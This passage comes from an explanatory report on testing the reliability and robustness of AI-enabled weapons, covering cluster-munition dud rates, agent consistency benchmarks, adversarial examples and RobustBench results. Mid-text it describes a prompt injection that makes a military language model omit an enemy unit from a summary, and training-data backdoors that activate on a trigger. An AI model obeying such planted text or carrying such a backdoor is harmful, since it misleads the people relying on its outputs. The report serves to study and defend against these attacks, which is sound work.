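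Israel hadn't released its firing records, so the researchers estimated the number of shells at each site from the spent parts lying on the ground. Three sites gave firm results:

- 19 duds from at most four shells, or at least 9.6 per cent
- 17 duds from three shells, or 11.5 per cent
- 6 duds from a single shell, or 12.2 per cent

Together that is 42 duds among no more than 392 bomblets, about 11 per cent and roughly ten times the Norwegian rate.

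Three sites are a small sample, and a biased one, because people reported only sites where they had found duds. If the true failure rate were 1 per cent, about 61 per cent of shells would leave no dud and so go unreported. The rest would leave an average of about 1.3 duds each, an apparent failure rate of 2.6 per cent, so this bias alone can't account for 11 per cent. The researchers might still have studied unusually bad sites by chance, but the local authority assigned sites for clearance by location, not by number of duds. Three further sites also suggested rates well above 1 per cent, though the researchers couldn't establish the number of shells there.

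Some choices in the study lowered the reported failure rate. At the third site, three more shells had hit the ground unopened or opened too low, leaving another 43 duds. King and colleagues excluded these because the bomblets had not caused the failures. Including them raises the failure rate at that site to 25 per cent. The lower figure is the right one for judging the bomblets' fuse, but it leaves out 43 of the 49 duds on the farmer's land.

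Figures for the "M85" may also not be comparable, because the name covers more than one version. Human Rights Watch notes that Israel made at least two, an older one and a newer one with the self-destruct device. King and colleagues identified the bomblets from photographs and counted only the newer version.

They give several reasons why the tests were too optimistic. The impact fuse worked so well on hard gravel that the trial of 9,408 bomblets tested the backup self-destruct device only 35 times, and it failed in nine of them. The backup also shares its arming mechanism and detonator with the main fuse, so it can't destroy a bomblet that never armed, and 95 of the 104 Norwegian duds were unarmed. Conditions in war are also worse, with tired gun crews, rough handling, soft ground, vegetation and ageing stock.

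It is unclear which of these causes mattered most in Lebanon. The ground there was mostly hard and the gunners were professionals working under little pressure, which should have helped. The Israeli bomblets were six or seven years older than the Norwegian ones. King and colleagues doubt that age made much difference to well-kept ammunition, but their data can't separate the effect of age from the other causes.

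In its *NOTICE OF RE RELEASE* for the study it first published in 2007, Norwegian People's Aid still rejects claims that any such bomblet can achieve a 1 per cent failure rate in combat. It adds that even a 1 per cent rate would have left about 40,000 duds in southern Lebanon, given the number of bomblets of all types used there.

Bomblets did ten times worse in war than on the range, but an autonomous munition will not necessarily show the same gap. King and colleagues expect a larger gap for bomblets than for other ammunition because mud can easily cushion a light, slow object and branches can easily catch it. Even so, Norway's test was large and carefully recorded, and its sample size did not make up for conditions missing from the range.

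### Where learned software breaks the assumptions

The formulas above treat trials as independent, each with the same chance of success. This assumption was already doubtful for the M85 and is more doubtful for a learned detector.

The detector's errors are concentrated in certain conditions. In *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, Browne and Bailey (2025) contrast mechanical systems, which typically fail in repeatable ways, with target-recognition software that excels in clear weather and fails in fog. They conclude that software that passes its tests in one scenario may fail them in others. An overall failure rate of 6 per cent could mean almost no failures in most places and failures on half of launches in a few.

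Repeated trials of one scene also provide less evidence than the same number of independent trials. A detector with frozen weights will normally give the same output each time testers replay a recording, so a thousand replays count as one trial. Real flights over one scene vary a little more. Suppose testers fly ten munitions over each of 30 scenes, and all 300 succeed. If the flights were independent, this would support a reliability of 99 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. To account for similarity within groups, statisticians divide the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of trials per scene and ρ is the correlation between their results. With ρ at 0.5, the 300 flights count as about 55 independent ones and support a reliability of only about 95 per cent. If all flights over a scene always have the same result, they count as 30 and support about 90 per cent. For the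 same money, the testers would learn more from 300 flights over 300 scenes.

Updates cast doubt on old results, so each retrained version needs testing again, though Pan and colleagues would limit the retest to whatever the change may have affected. If the army updated the munition's detector every month and wanted 299 clean flights for each version, it would need 3,588 a year. It could run old recordings through each new version far more cheaply, and this would catch many lost abilities, but a recording tests only the software and not the dive. (How to monitor a weapon in service belongs with the evidence for trustworthiness.)

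Browne and Bailey think an AI system may need thousands of simulated sorties or test cases, and the Department of Defense guidebook recommends extensive use of modelling and simulation. A simulator can fly a munition a million times overnight, which nearly eliminates the random error that comes from running a limited number of tests. But more simulated flights don't reduce the error that comes from differences between the simulation and the real world, such as dust that looks cleaner on a computer than it does through a scratched lens.

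Testers can look for that difference by comparing the simulator with real flights, but the number of real flights still limits what they can conclude. If 299 real flights all succeed, as the simulator predicted, the real failure rate could still be as high as 1 per cent. A claim of one failure in 100,000 flights would then depend almost entirely on the engineers' argument that the simulator is faithful. Simulators are more convincing as a way to find failures, because testers can try to reproduce a simulated failure on the range.

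None of these methods can measure the rarest errors. To show that the munition strikes an ambulance no more than once in 10,000 launches, testers would need 29,956 launches without such a strike. For once in a million, they would need about three million. A realistic programme of 300 flights provides very little evidence about either rate. Even a munition that struck an ambulance once in every 1,000 launches would have about a 74 per cent chance of completing all 300 flights without hitting one.

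### Language-model agents and repeated runs

A language-model agent is a program in which a model trained on text plans a task and carries it out by operating other software. The model usually chooses its words partly at random, so an agent may complete a task one time and fail it the next. Published tests of this consistency mostly concern office work and coding, not weapons, but they measure it more thoroughly than weapons trials can, because each run costs little and can be repeated many times.

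The standard measure is pass^k, which *ReliabilityBench* (2026) defines as the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k runs at the same task. If the runs are independent and each succeeds with probability p, pass^k equals p to the power k, so an agent that succeeds 90 per cent of the time has only about a 35 per cent chance of succeeding in ten consecutive runs. The similarly named pass@k is the probability of at least one success in k runs. It is suitable when the user can discard failed runs, which is not possible with strikes.

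In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) gave agents 507 tasks in areas such as retail, hotel bookings and insurance, and ran each task 20 times. Programs checked whether the company's records ended up correct, with nothing missing or extra.

| Model | Average success in one run | Success in all 20 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
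| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |

Claude Opus 5 leads Kimi-K3 by about 9 percentage points on average success, but by about 30 on success in all 20 runs. If Claude Opus 5 had a 66.5 per cent chance on every task, it would succeed in all 20 runs on about 0.03 per cent of tasks. It actually does so on 47.5 per cent, so its successes are concentrated in tasks it nearly always gets right. The same clustering makes a detector hard to test, but here it can help the user, who may be able to restrict the agent to those tasks. Kimi-K3 has fewer tasks to which it could safely be restricted.

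By the zero-failure formula, even 20 successes out of 20 support a success rate of only at least 86 per cent on that task, at 95 per cent confidence.

Estimates of pass^k can also be very rough. With c successes in n runs, the usual estimate is the number of ways to choose k runs from the c successes, divided by the number of ways to choose k runs from all n. *AgentWorld* (2026) gives an example with eight successes in ten runs, where the estimate of pass^8 is 1/45, or 2.2 per cent, and interprets this as the chance that eight users in a row are satisfied. But an agent with a true success rate of 80 per cent would satisfy eight users in a row about 17 per cent of the time. One more success in the ten runs would have raised the estimate to 20 per cent, and two more would have raised it to 100 per cent. The formula is correct on average over many tasks, but a good estimate for a single task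 needs many more runs than k.

Other tests found the same kind of drop. *AeroCopilotBench* (2026) had 12 models each attempt 73 aircraft emergency tasks three times in a simulated cockpit. In 30.6 per cent of model-task pairs, some runs succeeded and others failed, and the best model succeeded in all three runs on only 53 per cent of tasks. For most models, more than half the required steps missing from failed runs appeared in another run of the same task, so the cause was often not a lack of ability. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), a set of coding tasks, scores fell by a factor of two to three when models had to succeed in all three runs of a task rather than at least one.

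Despite such results, according to *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), researchers too often report an average based on a single run, which can't reveal inconsistency. A more capable model is not necessarily more consistent, either. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) treats consistency as independent of capability and argues for measuring it separately. But consistency is not a sufficient measure on its own, because an agent that fails every time is perfectly consistent. The pass^k metric avoids this problem by counting only successes.

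The definition of success matters as much here as it did on the munition's range. Pan and colleagues would record a failure when an agent reaches the right answer by unsound reasoning, and a success when it recognises that its reasoning is incomplete and asks a human for help. Li and colleagues checked the outcome, so an agent that reached the right records by luck would pass. They counted changing the wrong customer's record and changing nothing equally as failures, though they broke the failures down afterwards. Wrong changes made up 28 per cent of the failures of one older model, o3-pro, and 2 per cent of Claude Opus 5's. A company choosing between agents would want those figures for the same reason that an army wants a separate count of false alarms.

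All these tests except the single-run averages repeat an identical task. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) instead tested agents on ten versions of each type of task, varying details such as the names and values in the records, and measured whether they could complete all ten. With each of the four models tried, agents that used a fixed set of software tools completed at least one version of between 33 and 55 per cent of the types, but never all ten versions of any type. Weapons testers also need to measure this harder kind of reliability, because the munition will never encounter exactly the same vehicle in the same light and from the same angle twice.

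## Robustness to changed and hostile inputs

No flight will match the trials exactly, and in war the enemy will cause some of the differences on purpose. A munition is robust if it keeps its performance despite these differences, but a claim of robustness is incomplete until someone specifies which performance and which differences. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) calls these the "robustness of what" and the "robustness to what", and argues that robustness is not a fixed property of a system.

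A complete claim about the example munition might be that its detector still finds at least 85 per cent of target vehicles when snow covers the ground. This claim doesn't cover fog, fresh paint or false alarms. Suppose the detector finds 90 of 100 targets in snow, as it did in summer, but its false alarms on 900 other objects rise from 18 to 90. Testers who measure only the share of targets found will record no loss, although half of the detector's reports are now wrong.

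### Competing definitions

Testers can choose from several published definitions of robustness. Definitions for AI in general appear in *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2021), a technical report from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, and *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). For military systems, there are definitions in *Principles for Evaluation of AI/ML Model Performance and Robustness* (Brown, Curtis and Goodwin, 2021), from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, and *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a chapter of the National Academies' Air Force study.

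| Source | What the system must keep | Against which changes | Is an opponent included? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC | Its level of performance | "Any circumstances" | Not stated, though the report discusses inputs that fool a network |
| NIST | Its level of performance | "A variety of circumstances" | Mostly treated as a matter of security |
| Brown and colleagues | Performance, with a gradual decline | Small changes to the data, and shifts in the kind of data | Yes |
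| National Academies | The ability to meet mission requirements | Variations in the operational environment | Yes, explicitly |

No weapon with a camera works when mud covers the lens, so a literal reading of "any circumstances" would rule out all of them. An ISO/IEC draft of a later part of the same series defines a related term, stability, in a more testable way, as unchanged output under "specified perturbations".

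The definitions also set different standards. Suppose a contract requires the detector to find 85 per cent of targets, and snow cuts its rate from 90 per cent to 86. The detector still meets the mission requirement, so it is robust in the National Academies' sense, but it hasn't kept its level of performance. A detector that finds 60 per cent of targets in both sun and snow has kept its level but doesn't meet the requirement. A buyer therefore needs to know both the detection rate and how much it falls when conditions change.

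Definitions of robustness differ on whether it covers deliberate interference by an opponent, and this is the disagreement that matters most for weapons. An engineering definition from 2010, which SEBoK's *Robustness (glossary)* still lists, refers to correct function despite "invalid inputs or stressful environmental conditions", whoever caused them. The National Academies include both adversarial and non-adversarial changes. Brown and colleagues recommend testing with deliberately harmful inputs even when an attack is unlikely, because the tests may reveal weaknesses. *Measuring Robustness*, a British defence training card, lists spoofing as something developers should test against, and its publishers file it under reliability.

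NIST, by contrast, treats robustness and generalizability as the same property, and lists adversarial examples (inputs altered to cause an error) under security and resilience. It is revising the framework, so this division may change.

Papers on the EU's AI Act, a mainly civilian law, also disagree about whether robustness covers deliberate attacks. *Towards Assuring EU AI Act Compliance and Adversarial Robustness of LLMs* (2024) applies the Act's robustness duty to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and its cybersecurity duty to adversarial attacks. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) uses robustness to mean that a system continues to operate as intended when people deliberately try to subvert its safeguards.

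Two manufacturers can truthfully call their detectors robust even if one of them has tested only in rain. Such limited testing may be enough for civilian use. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024) describes a safety case for a track detector in which the developers may argue that robustness against attacks is irrelevant, provided a team of experts approves the argument. An army can't make that argument about a weapon. In *Software-Defined Defence*, Sofia, Mendez and colleagues (2026) accept that civilian methods are relevant to defence but ask what armed forces must add, test or harden for conditions that civilian developers never had to anticipate.

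### Natural changes

A natural change, such as a change in the weather, is one that nobody chose for its effect on the system. The National Academies note that a model with no training data from below-freezing conditions will be inaccurate in them. Other changes happen slowly, as dirt builds up on a sensor or the landscape changes. An update to the sensor's software can also change the data enough to affect the system's performance.

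If the manufacturer fits the example munition with a sharper camera, the detector may miss more vehicles because it was trained on the old camera's softer pictures. Brown and colleagues suggest testing a model on data from a new sensor and on threats absent from its training data.

Suppose the enemy welds metal cages onto its armoured vehicles to protect them from drones, and the new outline happens to confuse the detector. This counts as a natural change, even though an opponent made it, because the cages were not meant to fool software. It would count as hostile if the enemy noticed the effect and started fitting cages for that reason.

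The munition may give no sign that anything is wrong. According to the National Academies, AI models can't robustly detect when their input lies outside their training data.

Some inputs are so bad that the system should not try to handle them. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023) separates disturbances that an application should process correctly from those it should intercept, and requires developers to specify the boundary. They might decide that the munition should process images taken through light dust but intercept those taken with mud over the lens. Testers would then pass a munition for continuing to operate in dust but fail it for doing so with a muddy lens.

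### Hostile changes

An opponent can reduce a weapon's reliability just by making a known condition more common. The example munition's 94 per cent reliability in open country assumed that only one vehicle in ten would be partly hidden. If the enemy learns that the munition does badly against partly hidden vehicles and parks every vehicle under trees, the munition's success rate will fall to 70 per cent. Unlike haze, an enemy tactic may become more common because a detector handles it badly.

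Most research on hostile changes concerns deception at the time of use. In *Trustworthy AI*, Li, Qi and colleagues (2021) distinguish altering the data inside a computer from altering the object that a sensor observes. They point out that someone can easily wear patterned glasses to evade a face recognition system but would struggle to change the image in its memory. Similarly, an enemy facing the example munition can usually change the scene in front of the camera but not the numbers that the camera passes on.

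The second method, called poisoning, is to corrupt the training data before the weapon is built. Developers who use openly available pictures may collect some that an opponent has tampered with. In a backdoor attack, the tampered data trains the model to behave normally until a particular trigger appears. A detector with this backdoor could pass every trial in the previous section. The National Academies consider it intractable to test for all possible triggers. They also warn that retraining on data from operations gives an opponent another chance to influence what the model learns.

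A headquarters might use a language model to summarise reports or suggest targets, and an opponent can deceive such a model in a further way, by planting instructions in a document it is likely to read. Engineers call this prompt injection. It can work because the model receives both its user's request and the material to work on as text, and has no fully dependable way to tell an instruction from a passage that merely looks like one. A successful injection might make the model leave an enemy unit out of its summary, even though nobody has altered the model or its training data. The munition's detector is not exposed to this attack because it reads no text.

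*Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* treats adversarial examples as generally a sign of weaknesses in the model that matter even when no one is attacking it. But adversarial examples are a poor guide to how often a system will fail by chance. *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations* (2022) argues that they are insufficient for assessing robustness in the real world. For example, a tiny change that makes the detector miss a tank may almost never arise from dust and shadow.

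### The threat model

A threat model is a statement of what an opponent knows, what they can alter, and what error they want to cause. Robust accuracy is the share of cases that a system still handles correctly under the strongest attack tried, and it means little without a threat model.

Researchers commonly classify attacks as white-box, grey-box or black-box, depending on how much the attacker knows about the model or its defences (*A.I. Robustness*, 2022). A white-box attacker has the full model, while a black-box attacker can only observe how it responds. The National Academies think attacks that need unimpeded access to a model are unlikely to be practical against Air Force systems with normal protections. However, they add that an attack developed on a more accessible model may also work on the protected one.

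Their reassurance applies less well to a munition than to software on a guarded network. If the munition finds no target and enemy soldiers reach its preset spot first, they may have an intact copy of the detector to study.

The changes an opponent can make depend on the place and time. A tank crew can change their vehicle's surface and surroundings but probably not the munition's software. Physical changes are also harder to get right than changes to a stored image. A pattern on a vehicle has to keep working as the munition approaches and the angle shifts, because under the ten-frame rule the munition can still strike if the detector misses two frames.

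Who is harmed depends on which error an attacker causes. If the enemy hides a tank from the detector, the army's mission fails. If someone makes a bus look like a tank, the passengers may die. An enemy might want that error to discredit the army that launched the munition. Any wrong output is enough to hide a tank, but a bus is in danger only if the detector identifies it as a tank. Tests that only try to hide tanks therefore provide no evidence about whether a bus can be made to look like a tank.

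The two errors are connected through the threshold. If camouflage makes the detector miss tanks, the army may lower the threshold to catch more of them, but this also causes more false alarms, which put tractors and buses at greater risk.

### Camouflage, decoys and jamming

Soldiers deceived observers long before neural networks existed, and the same three questions can be used to describe both old and new methods.

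| Method | What the opponent alters | What the opponent needs to know | Error usually sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camouflage | The look of a real target | What the sensor can see | A missed target |
| Decoy | The surroundings, by adding a false target | What the target profile responds to | A strike on something worthless |
| Jamming | The signals the weapon receives | Which signals it uses | Lost navigation or a failed search |
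| Poisoned training data | What the detector learns | Where developers get their data | A missed target or a false alarm, perhaps only with a trigger |
| Planted instructions | Text that a language model reads | What the model is likely to read | A misleading summary or an unwanted action |

Jamming can make a weapon system fail without affecting its detector. If the enemy jams the example munition's satellite navigation, the detector may correctly recognise an armoured vehicle that lies outside the search rectangle. Testers who examine only the recognition software will miss this failure.

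A learned detector may miss a vehicle that a person can see plainly, because it can depend on details that people ignore. The National Academies note that signal noise too faint for a person to notice can confuse an AI system. An officer looking at the munition's footage therefore can't judge by eye whether a disguise will prevent detection.

People could fool older automatic weapons too, for instance by dropping flares to draw away a heat-seeking missile. But a learned detector's weaknesses are harder to predict than those of a weapon that follows a simple rule, so an enemy may find a weakness before the developers do.

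All the munitions in a batch run the same detector, so a disguise that defeats one will probably defeat the rest in similar conditions, whereas ten human lookouts might notice different things. The National Academies suggest considering "battle reserve" models, presumably detectors that an army keeps out of use until war so that opponents can't study them.

Developers can train a detector on examples of known attacks. According to the National Academies, such defences are ineffective against new attacks, and performance often falls as robustness to attack improves. An army that trains its detector on one kind of disguise may lose some accuracy on undisguised vehicles and still be fooled by a different disguise.

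### The Marines and the detection robot

The defence analyst Paul Scharre gives an example in his book *Four Battlegrounds*, which Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* retells. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was developing a system to detect people approaching a squad. Marines spent six days walking around in front of it to provide training data. On the seventh day, eight Marines tried to touch the robot without being detected, and all of them succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two approached under a cardboard box while giggling, and one held a fir tree in front of him.

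Scharre heard this story second-hand from Phil Root, a DARPA official. DARPA (2019) names Root as manager of the programme, Squad X, and describes a field test with Marines in California, so he was well placed to know. But the anecdote lacks figures a tester would want, such as how often the robot detected Marines who simply walked up to it on the seventh day. If it missed them too, the Marines didn't need the box or the tree to avoid detection.

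Eight misses in eight attempts suggest that the robot was bad at detecting such approaches. If the attempts were independent, its detection rate was probably below about 31 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence). But two of the Marines shared a box, and two somersaulted. Counting each pair as one attempt raises the limit to about 39 per cent.

The Marines' threat model was modest. They had a good idea of what the robot's training data contained because they had supplied it, and they tried to avoid detection by changing only their movements and appearance. Scharre attributes the result to distributional shift, meaning that the system received data unlike its training data. The Marines chose this shift to defeat the robot, although Scharre's explanation makes it sound like a natural change.

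The example munition has an easier task in one respect. Root told Scharre that a tank looks like a tank even when it moves, whereas a walking person looks different from a standing one. Scharre told Task & Purpose that the test did not indicate what AI could do in 2023. Developers could add somersaults and boxes to the training data, but the next group of Marines could try something else.

### Cybersecurity, resilience and generalization

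Cybersecurity means keeping intruders out of computers, networks and data. The National Academies consider cyber access the most likely route for attacks on military AI. They recommend "zero trust", an approach in which a network keeps checking the identity of every user, device and data source. Such checks can confirm that a picture came from the munition's camera, but not that the tank in the picture is real, so the Academies' claim that zero trust covers much, if not all, of the ways to attack an AI system seems too strong. They acknowledge in the same chapter that camouflage can work despite strong cyber defences.

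Poisoned data is a harder case because it involves both cybersecurity and robustness. Suppose the enemy posts doctored photographs of vehicles on a public website, and the munition's developers download them to train its detector. Nobody has broken into anything, but stricter checks on where data comes from, which are a cybersecurity measure, might have kept the photographs out. If some get through anyway, a robust detector would still work.

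NIST defines resilience as "the ability to return to normal function after an unexpected adverse event". The National Academies similarly use resilience to mean countering harmful effects after detection, and robustness to mean degrading gracefully. Other definitions make this distinction less clear. For example, a draft ISO/IEC standard (2024) defines resilience as the ability to provide required capability when faced with adversity, which could also describe robustness.

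Suppose jamming cuts off the munition's satellite navigation for two minutes. The munition recovers its position by comparing the ground below with a stored map, and it strikes the right vehicle. An engineer responsible for the navigation unit would call this resilience, because the unit failed and then recovered. A commander who looks only at the result would call it robustness, because the mission succeeded despite the jamming. If the munition had dived on a decoy, it could not have recovered, although the army could still have retrained the detector for later flights.

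Generalization is the ability to handle new cases of the same kind as those in training. Brown and colleagues measure it on new examples from the same distribution as the training data. To measure robustness, they alter those examples or use examples from a different distribution. Li, Qi and colleagues accept that generalization and robustness overlap, since researchers also treat performance on a different distribution as a generalization problem.

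When a system fails to detect a new variant of the target vehicle, such as one with a different turret, the training data determines whether the miss counts against reliability or robustness. If the training images covered six variants, a seventh could reasonably count as another case of the same kind, which makes the miss a reliability failure. If they covered only one, the new turret is a shift to a different kind of data, and the miss is a robustness failure. Testers therefore need to record which variants the training data covers before they classify the miss.

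## How robustness is measured

Reliability trials reproduce the conditions an army expects. Testers measure robustness by changing those conditions and recording how far performance falls. They can test natural changes, such as haze, at a range of severities. For changes an opponent might make, testers have to search for the one that lowers performance most, and they can't be certain they have found it.

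### Degradation curves

Brown and colleagues recommend plotting performance against the size of the change, which gives what they call a robustness curve. Suppose testers film the same target vehicles in progressively thicker haze and run two detectors on the recordings, with these invented results:

| Visibility | Vehicles found by detector A | Vehicles found by detector B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 km | 92% | 96% |
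| 8 km | 90% | 95% |
| 6 km | 87% | 93% |
| 4 km | 82% | 70% |
| 2 km | 66% | 12% |

Detector A degrades gracefully, meaning its performance falls gradually as the haze thickens. Detector B is better in clear air but nearly useless at 2 kilometres. If the contract requires 80 per cent, only A still meets it at 4 kilometres. Brown and colleagues would choose A because they favour models that tolerate larger changes before dropping below the required level, even if those models make a few more errors on unchanged data.

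The weather could reverse that choice. If visibility drops below 6 kilometres on only one day in a hundred, B will find more vehicles over a year. But an enemy who knew about B's weakness could use smoke to reduce visibility on the day of the attack.

The column averages, 83 per cent for A and 73 per cent for B, hide B's sharp drop in thick haze. Testers also need a separate curve for false alarms, because B's detection curve would look the same whether B marked nothing in thick haze or marked haystacks as targets.

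The horizontal axis also needs a unit. Brown and colleagues suggest the angle of rotation for a rotated image and the Euclidean norm (the square root of the sum of the squared changes) for altered pixels. For a new kind of data, they suggest a statistical distance between the old and new datasets, or a measure designed by experts. Such a distance may not reflect how difficult the new data are for the system. Snow changes most of the pixels in a picture but may leave the vehicle easy to recognise, while a new turret changes few pixels and may make the detector miss the vehicle.

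Researchers have measured robustness to natural changes most thoroughly on public collections of photographs. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues), a public benchmark for image classifiers, lists results for photographs that software has blurred, fogged or otherwise corrupted. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, an ordinary network correctly classifies 76.7 per cent of clean images and 39.5 per cent of corrupted ones. The accuracy of the best network on that list falls only from 81.4 to 67.6 per cent.

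The benchmark later added twelve corruptions that account for the scene's geometry, such as fog, low light and motion blur, each at five levels of severity. Croce and colleagues say these were added because they are more realistic and because developers may have fitted their models too closely to the old ones. Testers of the munition would face the same problem of overfitting if its manufacturer knew which artificial haze they would use.

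Official guidance has since superseded the principles that Brown and colleagues offered the Pentagon as advice in 2021. The Department of Defense manual on operational testing took effect in December 2024. Its *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) followed in February, and the guidebook on autonomous systems followed in September. Manuals set out the department's requirements, and guidebooks explain how to meet them, according to *Early and Developmental Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems* (Jordan and Sparrow, 2025).

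Newer guidance isn't always more exact. Brown and colleagues wanted the department to encourage robustness curves and, where appropriate, require them. The September guidebook's chapter on model metrics lists accuracy, precision, recall and response time, and calls for test cases with sensor failures and attacks, but not for a curve. A Pentagon checklist for responsible AI, Tradewind AI's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle*, includes a question about whether testers have evaluated a system against natural and adversarial perturbations. A team could truthfully answer yes after trying only one light mist and one weak attack.

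### Robust accuracy, attack success and the smallest change

For hostile changes, the usual measure is robust accuracy. Once a threat model has set out which changes the opponent can make, testers look for the worst result in each case and then average over the cases:

robust accuracy = (1/n) × Σ min c(xᵢ + d)

Here xᵢ is one of n cases, d is a change the threat model allows, and c is 1 if the system handles the altered case correctly and 0 if it doesn't. The minimum is over all allowed changes.

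Taking the minimum before the average can greatly lower the measured accuracy. Suppose testers have images of 100 target vehicles and ten camouflage patterns, and each pattern hides ten of the vehicles from the detector, so accuracy is 90 per cent under any one pattern. If all the patterns hide the same ten vehicles, robust accuracy is also 90 per cent. If no two patterns hide the same vehicle, robust accuracy is zero, because an enemy who matched the pattern to the vehicle could hide every one.

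Attack success rate is the share of initially correct cases that an attack turns into errors. If a detector finds 90 of 100 vehicles normally and 63 under attack, the attack success rate is 27/90, or 30 per cent. A poor detector can still score well on this measure. One that finds 60 of the vehicles normally and 54 under attack has an attack success rate of only 10 per cent, although it finds fewer vehicles than the first detector in both conditions.

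Testers can also look for the smallest change that causes an error in each case. The sizes of these changes give a degradation curve for attacks, because robust accuracy at a given size is the share of cases that were correct before any change and need a larger change to go wrong. Robust accuracy can fall steeply as attacks get larger. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports about 47, 33, 22 and 11 per cent for one small network design at four sizes of attack. A manufacturer who quoted only the 47 per cent would be giving a true figure, but only for the mildest attack.

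Brown and colleagues advise reporting results for both random and worst-case changes. If the detector finds 88 per cent of vehicles under random speckle but only 20 per cent when an attack program arranges the speckle, a dirty lens is probably tolerable, but an enemy with a copy of the software could make the detector miss most vehicles.

### Why an attack score is only an upper bound

If an attack fools a detector on an image, it shows that a harmful change to that image exists within the allowed limits. If the attack fails, a better one might still succeed. A score based on attacks can therefore overstate a system's robust accuracy on the tested images but can't understate it.

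In a small demonstration by Croce and colleagues, a network trained to resist attacks classifies 46 of 50 images correctly before any attack. A simple attack leaves 29 correct, a more accurate one leaves 27, and adding another method leaves 26. The robust accuracy therefore falls from 58 to 52 per cent, although the network and the images stay the same.

The exact worst case is a lower bound on performance because no other change of the same size could make the system do worse. Brown and colleagues mean this when they call the curves from optimised attacks a "lower bound". Real attack programs only approximate the worst case, and the scores they produce are usually higher than the true minimum, so a buyer can't treat a measured attack score as a guaranteed minimum.

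A score of 73.7 per cent on 10,000 images has a sampling error of about plus or minus 0.9 percentage points at 95 per cent confidence. Testing a million images would make that error much smaller, but the score would still be too high if the attack was weak.

### Defences that fell to better attacks

Developers have often published defences that seemed to work only because nobody had attacked them properly. An attack program typically uses the network's gradients, which show how a slight change to each pixel would affect the output. Some defences make the gradients useless, for example by adding randomness or steps that block the gradient calculation. The attack then fails, although images that would fool the network still exist.

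*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine learning conference that year and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Attacks designed to get round this effect defeated six of the seven completely and one partly.

The obvious response was for developers to test their own defences with attacks designed specifically for them, which researchers call adaptive attacks. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) defeated all thirteen of the published defences they examined, even though the developers had tried to do this. They chose the defences to teach particular lessons, so the result doesn't show how often defences fail in general. It does suggest that developers are poor judges of their own work, even when they know about the earlier failures.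 They have little reason to spend as long trying to break a defence as they spent building it.

AutoAttack, a standard attack that is not tailored to each defence, has exposed weaknesses in some of them. It combines four methods, some using the network's internals and some only its outputs. The paper *RobustBench* reports that, in almost all the evaluations researchers repeated, AutoAttack found lower accuracy under attack than the original publications had. In a late 2020 version of RobustBench's leaderboard, *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*, one defence from a 2019 conference classified about 89 per cent of unaltered images correctly, but only 0.28 per cent under attack. Another, from 2020, fell from 94 per cent to 0.26 per cent.

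To limit such surprises, RobustBench generally accepts only networks that have usable gradients, use no randomness and don't run an optimisation process on each image. Croce and colleagues explain that defences that break these rules often make attacks harder to run without making the network much more robust. They also invite outsiders to submit stronger attacks, because developers may tune their defences to AutoAttack.

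These rules make the scores easier to compare, but they exclude some products an army might want to buy. If a manufacturer protected the munition's detector by randomly resizing each frame, the detector would ordinarily be ineligible for the benchmark. To test it, the buyer would have to pay specialists to attack that particular defence with full knowledge of how it works.

Software can catch some of these false successes automatically. *Auto-ART* (2026), a preprint, reports a check that flagged 11 of 12 configurations known to hide their gradients. Twelve cases are too few to rely on, since the true detection rate could be only slightly above 60 per cent.

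### The RobustBench leaders

These are the highest robust accuracies that Croce and colleagues list for each image collection and limit on the attack:

| Images | Permitted change | Correct on unaltered images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 in any colour value | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10 | Total size of 0.5 | 95.54% | 84.97% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 in any colour value | 75.22% | 42.66% |
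| ImageNet | 4/255 in any colour value | 78.62% | 59.68% |

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain images 32 pixels square, in 10 and 100 categories respectively. A limit of 8/255 allows each colour value in each pixel to change by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, about 3 per cent of the range. "Total size" means the Euclidean norm of the change, with colour values running from 0 to 1. The ordinary networks listed for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet have a robust accuracy of zero.

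*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed all 186 attack-trained models on the benchmark, and the latest CIFAR-10 entries date from 2024. On CIFAR-10 with the 8/255 limit, a well-known method from 2018 scores 44 per cent, the leader in late 2020 66 per cent, and the 2024 leader 74 per cent. Most models score well below the leaders, and *VanillaBench* reports averages of 53 per cent for CIFAR-10 and 47 per cent for ImageNet at the limits in the table.

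Sources also disagree about which CIFAR-10 model is most robust. *MeanSparse* (2024) claims that its modification raises the leading model's robust accuracy from 73.71 to 75.28 per cent, and Bunzel repeats the higher figure. But Croce and colleagues list the modified model at 73.10 per cent, slightly below the original. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet too, they list the modified models below both the scores *MeanSparse* claims and the scores of the unmodified models. The benchmark records a lower score when somebody finds a stronger attack, so the modification may have appeared to improve robustness only because the attacks first used to test it were weaker.

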